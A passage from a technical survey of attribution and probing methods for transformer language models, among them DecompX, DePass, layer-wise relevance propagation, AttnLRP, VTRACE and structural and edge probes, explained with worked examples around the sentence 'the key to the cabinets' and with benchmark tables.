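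Because DecompX keeps each word's vector through the last layer, it can also pass the vectors through the final classifier, which gives each word a positive or negative score for every possible answer. On film-review sentences, masking the words that DecompX ranked highest lowered the probability of BERT's answer by 0.627 on average, compared with 0.416 for ALTI and 0.307 for GlobEnc. Keeping only the top tenth of the words lowered accuracy by 2.64 percentage points from 92.89%. Leaving the classifier out of the analysis worsened the results more than leaving out the feed-forward parts, so much of DecompX's advantage comes from scoring words for a specific answer.

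These results are from 2023 and concern small English text classifiers. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to GPT-type models with up to 70 billion parameters. It holds the attention weights and neuron activations fixed and carries the separate vectors forward in a single pass. The vectors can represent input words, attention heads or neurons.

DePass instead divides a neuron's output by applying a softmax to what each word contributes to the neuron's input, which gives positive shares that sum to 1. In the example above, "key" gets 98% of the 1.6 (1.57) and "to" gets 2% (0.03), whereas DecompX gave them 2.4 and −0.8. Both pairs add up exactly to the neuron's output, so an exact sum shows that the whole output has been divided up, but not that the division is right. Hong and colleagues nevertheless present exact sums as a sign of faithfulness.

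In one experiment, Hong and colleagues gave models false information along with a factual question. A probe had found a direction in the hidden states that separates true from false statements. The researchers used DePass to trace which tokens pushed the hidden state in the false direction, then masked those tokens.

| Model and test | No added information | False information | Older masking method | DePass masking |
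|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, CounterFact | 57.5% | 10.2% | 25.7% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CounterFact | 60.6% | 3.3% | 16.0% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2 7B, CounterFact | 39.4% | 6.5% | 23.9% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2 7B, TruthfulQA | 77.2% | 47.3% | 68.4% | 64.9% |

The older method masks tokens whose own hidden states point in the false direction, without tracing which words that content came from. DePass did better in most cases, but it did worse than the older method on both Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The success on CounterFact is good evidence that the scores identify words with a real effect, but weaker evidence about how that effect travels through the layers, because the test masks words in the input and does not change any link inside the network.

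### Drawing the routes

Tracing how "key" reached the last position requires links between hidden states as well as scores for words. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) build a graph of these links. They start from the final hidden state above "cabinets" and list the vectors that the last layer summed to make it. They keep only those whose share, by ALTI's closeness measure, exceeds a threshold such as 0.04. They then repeat this for the hidden states that those vectors came from, until they reach the embeddings. The feed-forward part counts as a single link and isn't divided among words.

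"Information Flow Routes" tested its method on GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should end with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found the attention heads responsible for this prediction by patching, which means replacing activations with ones from a contrasting sentence. Most of the heads in the new method's graphs were among those they had found. The new method took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 examples, compared with the 8 minutes reported for an automated patching method.

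The graphs also contained heads that are active in almost any sentence, such as those that attend to the previous token. These heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for contrasting sentences. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, reports the same tendency. Information Flow Routes doesn't need matched pairs of sentences, but it finds larger circuits with more general-purpose parts.

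A threshold of 0.04 would also remove ten links with a share of 0.03 each, although together they supply 30% of the hidden state. The graph also doesn't depend on a chosen output, so it can show a plausible route from "key" to the last position, but it can't show that the route affected the verb.

### The cost of holding attention fixed

The six methods that work across layers differ in what they pass on and what they return.

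| Method | What it passes between layers | Feed-forward part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | One number per pair of positions, from length | Left out | A score per word |
| ALTI | One number per pair of positions, from closeness | Left out | A score per word |
| ALTI-Logit | ALTI's numbers | Scored, but not divided among words | A score per word for a chosen output |
| DecompX | A vector per word | Divided by a straight line | A score per word for each answer |
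| DePass | A vector per word, head or neuron | Divided by a softmax | A score for a chosen output or direction |
| Information Flow Routes | Links above a threshold | A single link | A graph |

These methods all treat the attention weights from the original run as constants. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, count this among the simplifying assumptions that make it possible to divide a logit among words. ALTI-Logit, for example, also treats the standard deviation in each normalisation as a constant. With both fixed, an attention block is a weighted sum, which is easy to divide.

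These methods can't explain why a head attended where it did. "The key to the cabinets" needs "is", while "the key and the cabinets" needs "are", although neither "to" nor "and" has a grammatical number. The word "to" may affect the choice of "is" mainly by changing where the heads attend.

In the earlier softmax example, a head at "cabinets" gave "key" a score of 2 and so a weight of 0.50. Suppose the score is 2 only because an earlier layer used "to" to mark "cabinets" as part of a phrase about the key. Without that mark, the score would be 0 and the weight would drop to 0.12. If the transformed vector from "key" has a length of 2, its contribution would fall from 1.0 to 0.24. About three-quarters of what "key" adds therefore depends on "to", but a method that holds the weights fixed attributes all of it to "key".

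The same applies to the sentence about Mary and John. The second "John" matters because it shows which of the two names is the giver. If a head then copies "Mary" to the last position, the copied vector comes from "Mary", so the second "John" may get little credit for ruling out "John".

Value zeroing holds the attention weights fixed on purpose, because it measures how much content moved between positions in the actual run. Fixed weights are an advantage for that measurement, but explaining why the model chose "is" also requires knowing what determined those weights.

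Jantsch and colleagues include this second influence by sending credit back through the queries and keys as well as the values. Exact sums are harder to achieve this way because a softmax gives non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output can't be credited to any input. Jantsch and colleagues therefore use an approximation whose scores no longer add up to the logit. Their method found influential words in Llama 3.1 8B better than DePass or Information Flow Routes did, but it also treats the feed-forward part differently, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from including the queries and keys.

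To check whether holding the attention weights fixed has left something out of the scores for a particular sentence, the analyst replaces "to" with "and", runs the model again, and compares the attention weights on "key" in the heads that contributed most. If the weights change substantially, the scores from the first run left out part of the role of "to".

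## Tracing a prediction back to the words

DecompX and DePass keep a separate vector for each word and carry these vectors forward to the output. An analyst can also work backward from the output, dividing the logit of "is" among the parts of the network that produced it, layer by layer, until all of it is assigned to the input words. The main method for this is Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 to identify which pixels led a network to its classification of a picture.

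### Dividing a logit

LRP gives the chosen output a relevance equal to its value and every other output a relevance of zero. To explain the choice between "is" and "are", the analyst sets the relevance of "is" to its logit and the relevance of "are" to the negative of its logit, so that the total is the difference between the two logits. Each rule below multiplies the incoming relevance by fixed shares, so this gives the same scores as tracing the two logits separately and subtracting the results.

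Every layer then passes its relevance to the layer below without changing the total. If $R_t^{(l)}$ is the relevance at position $t$ after layer $l$, then for every layer, down to the embeddings at $l=0$,

$$\sum_t R_t^{(l)}=\text{logit}(\text{is})-\text{logit}(\text{are})$$

This property, called conservation, means each score can be read as a share of the gap. If the gap is 3.5 and "key" receives 2.8, "key" accounts for four-fifths of it.

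Much of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums. When inputs $x_i$ with weights $w_{ij}$ add up to an output $z_j$, LRP divides the relevance of $z_j$ in proportion to what each input contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

This is the epsilon rule, named after the small number $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to an output of 2, and the output has a relevance of 4. The relevance can differ from the output's value because it depends on what later layers do with the output. If we ignore $\epsilon$, the first input receives 3/2 of the relevance, which is 6, and the second receives −1/2 of it, which is −2, so the two still add up to 4. The negative score means that the second input counted against the chosen answer, as "cabinets" would if it pushed the verb towards "are".

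Relevance scores can become very large when big contributions nearly cancel out. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) show in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that this can happen at residual connections. If a connection adds 1,000 and −999, and the result of 1 has a relevance of 1, the two inputs receive scores of 1,000 and −999, which add up to the correct total but are not much use individually.

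Constant terms, or biases, also receive some of the relevance. If the inputs contribute 3 and −1 and the bias adds 2, the output is 4. If that output has a relevance of 4, the inputs receive 3 and −1 and the bias receives 2, so the words' scores add up to less than the logit. In their 2025 comparison of methods, Arras and colleagues recommend testing the software by setting all biases to zero, since the scores should then add up to the logit.

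A non-linear function with one input and one output passes on all its relevance. In the earlier DecompX example, a neuron received 3 from "key" and −1 from "to", and turned the total of 2 into 1.6. If that neuron has a relevance of 1.6, LRP gives 2.4 to "key" and −0.8 to "to", the same division as DecompX. Compared with DecompX, LRP covers only one chosen output at a time, but it needs only one backward pass and also scores every neuron on the way. Unlike ALTI-Logit, it doesn't stop at the feed-forward parts.

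### How to divide a product

The epsilon rule doesn't cover cases where a network multiplies two of its own values. An LSTM multiplies a signal by a gate, and a transformer multiplies a value vector by an attention weight. There is no obvious way to divide the product's relevance between the two factors, because neither would have produced anything alone.

In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) introduced the LSTM rule mentioned earlier, which gives the whole 2 to the signal and nothing to the gate. They argue that the gate has already had its effect by determining the size of the product, and so how much relevance the product received from above. They tried the rule on an LSTM that rates film reviews on a five-point scale. In their explanations of the rating "very negative", "n't" counted against that rating before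 "waste" and in favour of it before "funny". A method based on squared gradients could not make this distinction because all its scores are positive.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) likewise assigns all the relevance to the value vector by treating the attention weights as constants. This corrects a simpler method, gradient times input, which multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input. In a product $ab$, the slope with respect to $a$ is $b$, and the slope with respect to $b$ is $a$, so each receives $ab$ and the product is counted twice. Errors like this make some attention heads look more or less important than they are.

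As in forward methods, treating attention as constant gives no credit to a word that only changes where a head attends. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore split the relevance equally between the attention weights and the value vectors they multiply. They justify the equal split with Shapley values, since the product would be zero if either factor were zero.

| Method | Value vector | Attention weight | Total |
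|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| LRP with constant attention | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Splitting relevance equally between the factors is a convention. The argument for it from Shapley values depends on comparing each factor with zero, which is a strange comparison for an attention weight because a softmax never produces zero. Arras and colleagues found that neither version of LRP is better on every family of models.

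### Softmax and normalisation

AttnLRP has to pass the relevance of the attention weights back to the matching scores that determined them. For scores $s_i$ and attention weights $a_i$, the rule is

$$R(s_i)=s_i\Big(R(a_i)-a_i\sum_k R(a_k)\Big)$$

The earlier softmax example had scores of 0, 2, 1, 0 and 1 for "the key to the cabinets", which gave weights of 0.07, 0.50, 0.18, 0.07 and 0.18. Suppose the weight on "key" has a relevance of 1 and the others have none. The score for "key" then receives 2 × (1 − 0.50) = 1.00. The scores for "to" and "cabinets" receive −0.18 each, because raising either one would reduce the weight on "key". The two scores of zero receive no relevance.

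These amounts add up to 0.64. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing 0.36 to a hidden bias, because the softmax would give each position a weight of 0.2 even if all five scores were zero. The reasoning is sensible, but oddly, adding 1 to all five scores raises the relevance of the score for "key" from 1.00 to about 1.50 without changing any attention weight. The total relevance stays at 0.64, so only its division among the scores changes.

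Each score is the product of a query and a key vector, so AttnLRP again splits its relevance equally between the two. The query at "cabinets" receives 0.32, and some of this can reach "to" if that word influenced the query.

Normalisation causes the opposite problem to products. Doubling a hidden state before normalisation leaves the result almost unchanged, so gradient times input assigns almost no relevance to the vector as a whole. Ali and colleagues calculated the fraction of relevance that survives, which is about one part in a million with a typical setting and a variance of 1. They restore the total by treating the standard deviation as a constant, and Achtibat and colleagues use the same rule. A word therefore gets no relevance for making the hidden state longer, even though this shrinks every other word's contribution after normalisation.

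### LRP as a modified gradient

In the epsilon rule, $R_j/z_j$ is the amount of relevance per unit of output. Without $\epsilon$, the rule becomes

$$R_i=x_i\sum_j w_{ij}\frac{R_j}{z_j}$$

The sum is what ordinary software computes when it sends a gradient back through a weighted sum. LRP is therefore the same as gradient times input on a network whose non-linear steps have been replaced with suitable linear ones. An analyst can carry it out as follows:

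1. Mark the attention weights and the standard deviations as constants, so that gradients don't pass through them.
2. Replace each non-linear function with multiplication by a constant, the ratio of its output to its input in this run.
3. Run the text through the network, and compute the gradient of the logit difference with respect to each token's embedding.
4. Multiply each embedding by its gradient, number by number, and add up the results for each token.

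None of the changes alters the network's output. For AttnLRP, gradients still flow through the attention weights, but the analyst writes each product as the sum of two halves and marks one half as constant. This halves the product's gradients without changing its value. Arras and colleagues proved that these shortcuts match the explicit rules and found them about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the explicit version in LXT, the AttnLRP team's software library.

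*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) points out that LRP is identical to plain gradient times input, as some researchers have described it, only under two conditions. LRP must use the epsilon rule without $\epsilon$, and the network's only non-linear steps must be max pooling and ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. LSTMs and transformers don't meet these conditions.

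With the shortcut, someone still has to find and edit the right lines of code for each network design, as in MambaLRP for state space models. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) removes much of this work by applying LRP to the graph of elementary operations that the software already records to compute gradients. The method is described in the subtitle as model-agnostic, but like other forms of LRP it needs access to the network's internals.

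### From scores to links between words

Standard LRP returns one score per word, but its backward pass can start and stop anywhere in the network. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) uses LRP to measure the association between any two neurons in a transformer, and scores the attention heads in a chosen layer by stopping the pass there.

Stopping LRP partway through the layers also helps show the routes by which words affect the prediction. Suppose the gap between "is" and "are" is 3.5, and LRP assigns 1.2 of it to the position of "to" after layer six. The analyst can set the relevance at all other positions to zero and continue backward. If 0.9 of the 1.2 arrives at the word "key", then by LRP's rules 0.9 of the 3.5 came from "key" through the position of "to".

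To explain a hidden state instead of a predicted verb, the analyst has to reduce the hidden state to a single value. One option is to measure how far it points along a meaningful direction, such as the one that separates singular from plural subjects in Gemma 2B. Tracing back from that value would show which words supplied the information about whether the subject was singular or plural, even if the verb didn't depend on it.

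Tracing can also start at a single neuron. Achtibat and colleagues used relevance scores to find a neuron that helped Phi-1.5, a small model, continue "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". The neuron responds to texts about cold. When they switched it off and strongly activated a neuron associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This is weak evidence for the relevance scores, because activating the second neuron might have changed the answer by itself.

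Chefer and colleagues produce a full table of links for a chosen output. They multiply the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient, discard negative results, and average over heads. They then add the identity matrix to account for the residual connection and multiply the layers together, as rollout does. Unlike rollout's table, theirs depends on the chosen output, but it cannot show that a word counted against that output because negative results are discarded. In their own tests, Achtibat and colleagues left out the version of LRP that this method uses because it was numerically unstable.

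Other methods score pairs of words directly. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced BiLRP, which explains why a network finds two inputs similar. It applies when the similarity is a dot product of two vectors, one for each input. Suppose the first number is 2 in one sentence's vector and 3 in the other's, so their product adds 6 to the similarity. If LRP attributes 1.5 of the 2 to "key" and 2 of the 3 to "lock", the pair receives 1.5 × 2 = 3 of the 6. BiLRP repeats this for every position in the vectors and adds up the results to get the pair's score.

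The method needs a backward pass for each number in each vector, so Eberle and colleagues add a layer that shortens the vectors. They worked with images, including scans of historical astronomical tables. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) later applied the method to networks that compare texts. In principle, the same calculation could explain an attention score, which is also a dot product. It would show which pairs of words led "cabinets" to attend to "key". In pythia-1b, where queries and keys have 256 numbers each, this would take 512 backward passes per score.

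Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, propose Integrated Hessians, which looks for words that affect an output jointly. It builds on Integrated Gradients, a method that moves the input in small steps from a neutral baseline to its actual value and averages the gradient along the way. The score of one word is itself a function of all the words, so Janizek and colleagues apply the method a second time to find out how much word $j$ affected the score of word $i$. For an input $x$, a baseline $x'$ and an output $f$, the result for two different inputs is

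$$\Gamma_{i,j}=(x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

A transformer correctly classified "this movie was not bad" as a positive review, and the interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive. A simpler network misclassified the sentence, and most of its interactions were negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad". Separate scores for "not" and "bad" would not show that the transformer had combined them.

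The pair scores from Integrated Hessians, including each word's score with itself, add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. But the method can divide this difference misleadingly. If the output is the product of two inputs and equals 2, with a baseline of zero, neither input has any effect alone. Yet the method gives 0.5 to each input by itself and only 1 to the pair. It also finds no interactions in ReLU networks, because the second derivatives of ReLUs are zero, unless the analyst replaces the ReLUs with a smooth approximation.

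Integrated Hessians shows that two words jointly affected the output, but not in which layer the network combined them. To trace how they interacted through the layers, the analyst has to return to measuring relevance inside the network.

### The position of a word

Work since 2025 has mostly fixed specific gaps in these methods. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignore position. GPT-2 adds a position code to each word's embedding, so part of the relevance assigned to the sum belongs to the code. If a value of 0.3 in the embedding is added to a value of 0.1 in the code, and the sum has a relevance of 0.8, the word should receive 0.6 and its position 0.2. Relevance is not conserved if the 0.2 is left out.

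Pythia, Llama and many other models instead rotate every query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Building on AttnLRP, Bakish and colleagues assign half of the relevance of each rotated query and key to the rotation, and keep a separate record for every layer. LRP with constant attention can't do this, because it sends no relevance to queries or keys.

Separate records of word and position relevance could distinguish a head that attends to "key" because of its meaning from one that attends to whichever word comes second. This would help in studying attention sinks, which in GPT-2 depend far more on position than on the word. In some of the researchers' tests, positional relevance alone identified important inputs better than leading methods did. Their final score adds up only the positive parts of a token's word and position relevance, so it can't show that "cabinets"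 counted against "is". An analyst interested in verb number should therefore keep the signed parts separate.

### Adjustable shares

Layer-wise Target Propagation (Jantsch et al., 2026) sends credit through queries and keys. It starts with the output matrix's column for the chosen word, then carries this vector backward, adjusting it at each layer. The dot product of the adjusted vector and a hidden state gives that state's contribution to the word's logit, including its indirect effects through later layers. Forward methods would need a separate run for each component to measure these contributions.

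The calculation has the form of a modified gradient times an input. It differs from LRP mainly in letting the analyst choose how to divide attention among the query, key and value paths, as long as the shares add up to 1. LRP with constant attention corresponds to shares of 0, 0 and 1, and AttnLRP to ¼, ¼ and ½. The method has a similar setting for the feed-forward parts of models such as Llama, which multiply two transformed versions of their input, one acting as a gate.

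Jantsch and colleagues tested their method on Llama 3.1 8B by erasing the words with the highest scores and, separately, all the other words. Their overall score is the difference between the two cases in how much of the correct answer's probability remained, so higher is better. The method scored 28.1 on factual statements, 74.8 on questions about a passage and 30.2 on film reviews. The second-best method each time was raw attention from the last position, either from the last layer alone or averaged, which scored 19.6, 72.4 and 11.9. On questions about a passage, the new method was hardly better than averaging attention weights. The comparison doesn't include LRP or AttnLRP, so we can't tell from it whether adjustable shares improve on fixed ones.

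### Beyond one logit and one slope

A single logit is a poor target when many continuations would do. In a translation, for instance, several phrasings may be equally likely, and the scores for one of them depend on an arbitrary choice. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, offer three targets. Each is a direction $v$ in the final hidden state $y$, and the influence of the token with embedding $x_t$ is

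$$\text{Influence}_t=\left\lVert v^{\top}\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}\right\rVert_2$$

Each scope measures the largest movement of the hidden state along a direction $v$ that a tiny change to a token's embedding could cause, relative to the size of the change. The Semantic Scope uses the direction that most increases one word's logit. The Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small movement would most change the whole set of probabilities. The Temperature Scope uses the direction of the hidden state, because a longer vector makes the model more confident. Each scope requires one backward pass.

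On two benchmarks and six models, the Fisher and Temperature Scopes did significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of 12 cases. They are less suited to studying verb number, because in "the key to the cabinets" the direction that changes the probabilities most might separate verbs from prepositions rather than "is" from "are". An analyst would do better to set $v$ to the difference between the output matrix's columns for "is" and "are". The influence is a length, so it is never negative, and the influences don't add up to the logit.

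Gradients have another weakness. If a function is flat at the current input, its slope is near zero, even though a larger change to the input might have a big effect. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, which scores a word in three ways. First, it follows attention to the last position as rollout does, weighted by the lengths of the value vectors. Second, it estimates second derivatives, which measure how fast the slope is changing. Third, it masks the word and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. The final score is the first quantity multiplied by a weighted sum of the other two.

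The second derivatives add less than HETA's name suggests. Pramanik and colleagues use the example of $\log(1+e^z)$, which is nearly flat when $z$ is very negative. At $z=-10$, its slope and second derivative are both about 0.000045. In that case, only masking would reveal the word's importance, and masking requires a separate run for each word. HETA also uses only the second derivatives for a word's own embedding, so unlike Integrated Hessians it doesn't score pairs. It multiplies everything else by the first quantity, so a word that rollout misses gets a low score even if masking shows that the word matters.

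### Words the model has written itself

Current models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model receives "the key to the cabinets", writes that the subject is singular, and then answers "is". LRP may assign most of the relevance for "is" to the word "singular". The model generated that word in an earlier step and then read it like any other token, so the backward pass from "is" doesn't continue to the words that led the model to write "singular".

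To continue, the analyst has to explain the generated word as well and join the two explanations. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, describe two earlier methods that attempt this. FlashTrace repeats the tracing for a limited number of steps, and FlowTracer calculates a flow through a graph of attention. Their own method, VTRACE, includes every path. It builds a table $W$ of direct contributions from each token to each later one, and scales the table so that its largest entry is 1. It then adds up paths of all lengths, with a factor $\gamma$ that controls how much longer paths count:

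$$R=\gamma W+\gamma^2W^2+\gamma^3W^3+\dots=(I-\gamma W)^{-1}-I$$

The sum ends because no token can contribute to an earlier one. Suppose $\gamma=1$, "key" contributes 0.1 directly to "is" and 0.8 to "singular", and "singular" contributes 0.5 to "is". The total contribution of "key" to "is" is then 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Yuan and colleagues developed VTRACE for models that process both pictures and text. In one example, the relevant part of the picture was an officer's cap. Among the picture's 176 patches, the cap ranked 164th by direct contribution, 51st by the strongest single path and 2nd by all paths together.

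They compared VTRACE with other methods on Qwen3-VL-8B. They removed the highest-scoring tokens step by step and measured how likely the model's original response remained, then restored the tokens in the same order. The table gives average likelihoods on MMStar, a set of questions about pictures, with picture and text tokens ranked together.

| Method | Restoring tokens (higher is better) | Removing tokens (lower is better) |
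|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.489 | 0.245 |
| Attention rollout | 0.501 | 0.273 |
| FlowTracer | 0.506 | 0.226 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.507 | 0.222 |
| AttnLRP | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| FlashTrace | 0.554 | 0.204 |
| VTRACE | 0.581 | 0.180 |

AttnLRP, which wasn't designed to trace through generated text, did better than every other method except FlashTrace and VTRACE. It also beat FlashTrace when the researchers ranked only the picture tokens. The test measures the likelihood of the whole response, including the reasoning, so a token that directly affected the reasoning counts even if the method does no tracing. VTRACE also rescales the scores for pictures and text to match the measured effect of each, which may explain part of its lead in the combined ranking.

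VTRACE averages its direct contributions over all layers, so it can show that "key" affected "is" through "singular", but not in which layers. It also discards negative contributions, so it can't show that a word opposed the answer. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sign. It compares two versions of the input for a fixed response and sends the difference in output backward through the network. Each step uses the slope of the straight line between the two versions rather than the slope at one point, so a large change counts in full even where the function is flat. A word's score is the dot product of the change in its embedding and the slope that reaches it.

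On a model with ordinary attention, DeltaTrace found relevant passages hidden in long texts more reliably than FlashTrace, by 6 to 24 percentage points. It also handles models that replace some of their attention layers with linear attention, which omits the softmax and needs less computation.

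## Decoding grammatical relations from hidden states

Researchers train a small model, called a probe, on hidden states from sentences with known grammar. The probe tests whether the hidden states contain enough information to recover a grammatical relation, such as the link between a verb and its subject. Unlike backward tracing, probing does not start from a prediction.

### The structural probe

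Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed a probe that recovers a whole parse at once. A dependency parse is a tree, so one can count the links on the path between any two words. In "the key to the cabinets opens doors", "key" and "doors" depend on "opens", "to" depends on "key", and "cabinets" depends on "to". Leaving out the articles, the distances are:

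| | key | to | cabinets | opens | doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| key | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| to | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| cabinets | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| opens | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| doors | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

"Cabinets" comes right before the verb but is three links away from it, while "key" is four words away but only one link away. The distances also determine the tree, because two words are linked whenever the distance between them is 1.

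The probe is a single matrix $B$, the same for all sentences. It transforms the hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$ of two words, and training adjusts it until the squared distance between the results is close to the tree distance $d_T$:

$$\min_B \sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(w_i,w_j)-\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\Big|$$

Dividing by the square of the sentence length $|s|$ keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs of words, from dominating.

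Hewitt and Manning report that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones, and geometry may explain why. "Key" is linked to "the", "to" and "opens", so each of these words is one step from "key" and two steps from the others. To match those step counts with ordinary distances, each pair of the three words would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of "key", which is impossible. Squared distances can match them if every link has its own direction, at right angles to the rest. For example, if "opens" is at (0, 0, 0), "key" at (1, 0, 0), "to" at (1, 1, 0) and "cabinets" at (1, 1, 1), the squared distance from "cabinets" to "opens" is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which matches the table.

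To turn predicted distances into a parse, the researchers compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. A second probe uses the squared length of each word's transformed vector to predict the word's depth, which is the number of links between it and the main word of the sentence. In any link, the deeper word depends on the other.

They tested both probes on Wall Street Journal sentences, using BERT and ELMo, an older model with two LSTM layers.

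| Source of the tree | Correct links | Correct main word |
|---|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| The same vectors, averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| The same vectors, passed through a random-weight LSTM | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 of 12 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
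| BERT-large, layer 15 of 24 | 82.5% | 89.4% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 of 24 | 81.7% | 90.1% |

The random-weight LSTM is the most informative baseline because it combines information from different words but has learned nothing about language. BERT-large beats it by almost 23 points, so most of the gap must come from training. Accuracy stopped improving once the transformed vectors had 64 to 128 dimensions, compared with 1,024 in the original hidden states.

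The structural probe identifies which words are linked but not the type of link. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) extends it with the polar probe, which uses the angle between two words' vectors to represent the type of relation, such as subject or object.

### Edge probing and the order of the layers

In edge probing, the researcher supplies two stretches of text that have a known relation, and a probe predicts the relation's label from their hidden states. Given the hidden states at "atmosphere" and "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun", for example, the probe should predict "subject". Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, gave the probe no access to other positions, so any information it used about the rest of the sentence had to come from context mixing.

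The probe scored 95.4 out of 100 on dependency labels with BERT-large and 80.2 with word vectors that contained no context, because the words alone are often enough to predict the label. Context therefore adds about 15 points, and much of that gain comes from nearby words. Across all the tasks, a baseline that used two words on either side closed 79% of the gap between ELMo's plain word vectors and the full model. However, ELMo handled long distances better. Its score on dependency labels fell by only 7 points when eight words separated the pair, while the local baselines' scores dropped quickly.

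In a follow-up, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used edge probing to find which layers contain which kind of information. They gave each probe a weighted average of all the layers and let it learn the weights. They also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and measured how much each added layer improved the score. Both measures gave the same order for BERT-large: parts of speech came first, then phrases, dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing).

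This order is an average, and individual sentences can differ. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled "Toronto" as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after the probes identified "Toronto" as the one getting "smoked". The two measures also put the same task at quite different depths. Most examples were solvable in the first seven layers, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think easy cases allow shortcuts, so a statement like "BERT handles dependencies in layer ten" would depend as much on the measure used as on BERT.

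### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A large enough probe might learn grammar from its training labels, using the hidden states only to identify the words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring this risk by training the same probe a second time on labels that have no linguistic meaning.

The control task for parts of speech randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, so if "key" gets the tag for past-tense verbs, it has that tag in every sentence. The control task for dependency links randomly assigns each word one of three rules: link to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag or rule. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table gives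 results for ELMo's first layer.

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Dependency links | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency links | Bilinear, with dropout | 90.4% | 73.7% | 16.7 |
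| Dependency links | Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

A bilinear probe scores a pair of words by multiplying their hidden states through one matrix. Dropout, which randomly blanks out part of the input during training, made the bilinear probe much more selective but hardly helped the probes with hidden layers.

The last row is the most worrying for anyone studying relations between words. The large probe found 3.3 points more real links than the bilinear one, but it learned nonsense links even better than real ones. This low selectivity means that it could have memorised the real links, but doesn't prove that it did. Hewitt and Liang also allow that some syntactic information may be present in a form that a bilinear probe can't extract.

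Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes it easier to identify the word.

Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompting-based probe scored about 74% on random part-of-speech labels, which made it look unselective, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The researchers question the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe. A hidden state usually still identifies its own word, as Brunner and colleagues found in BERT, and the word determines the random label, so the network supplies part of the information the probe needs. Selectivity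 is therefore safer for comparing probes on the same hidden states than as an absolute measure of what a network represents. It is still standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as the baseline for interpreting a probe's accuracy.

### Information present and information used

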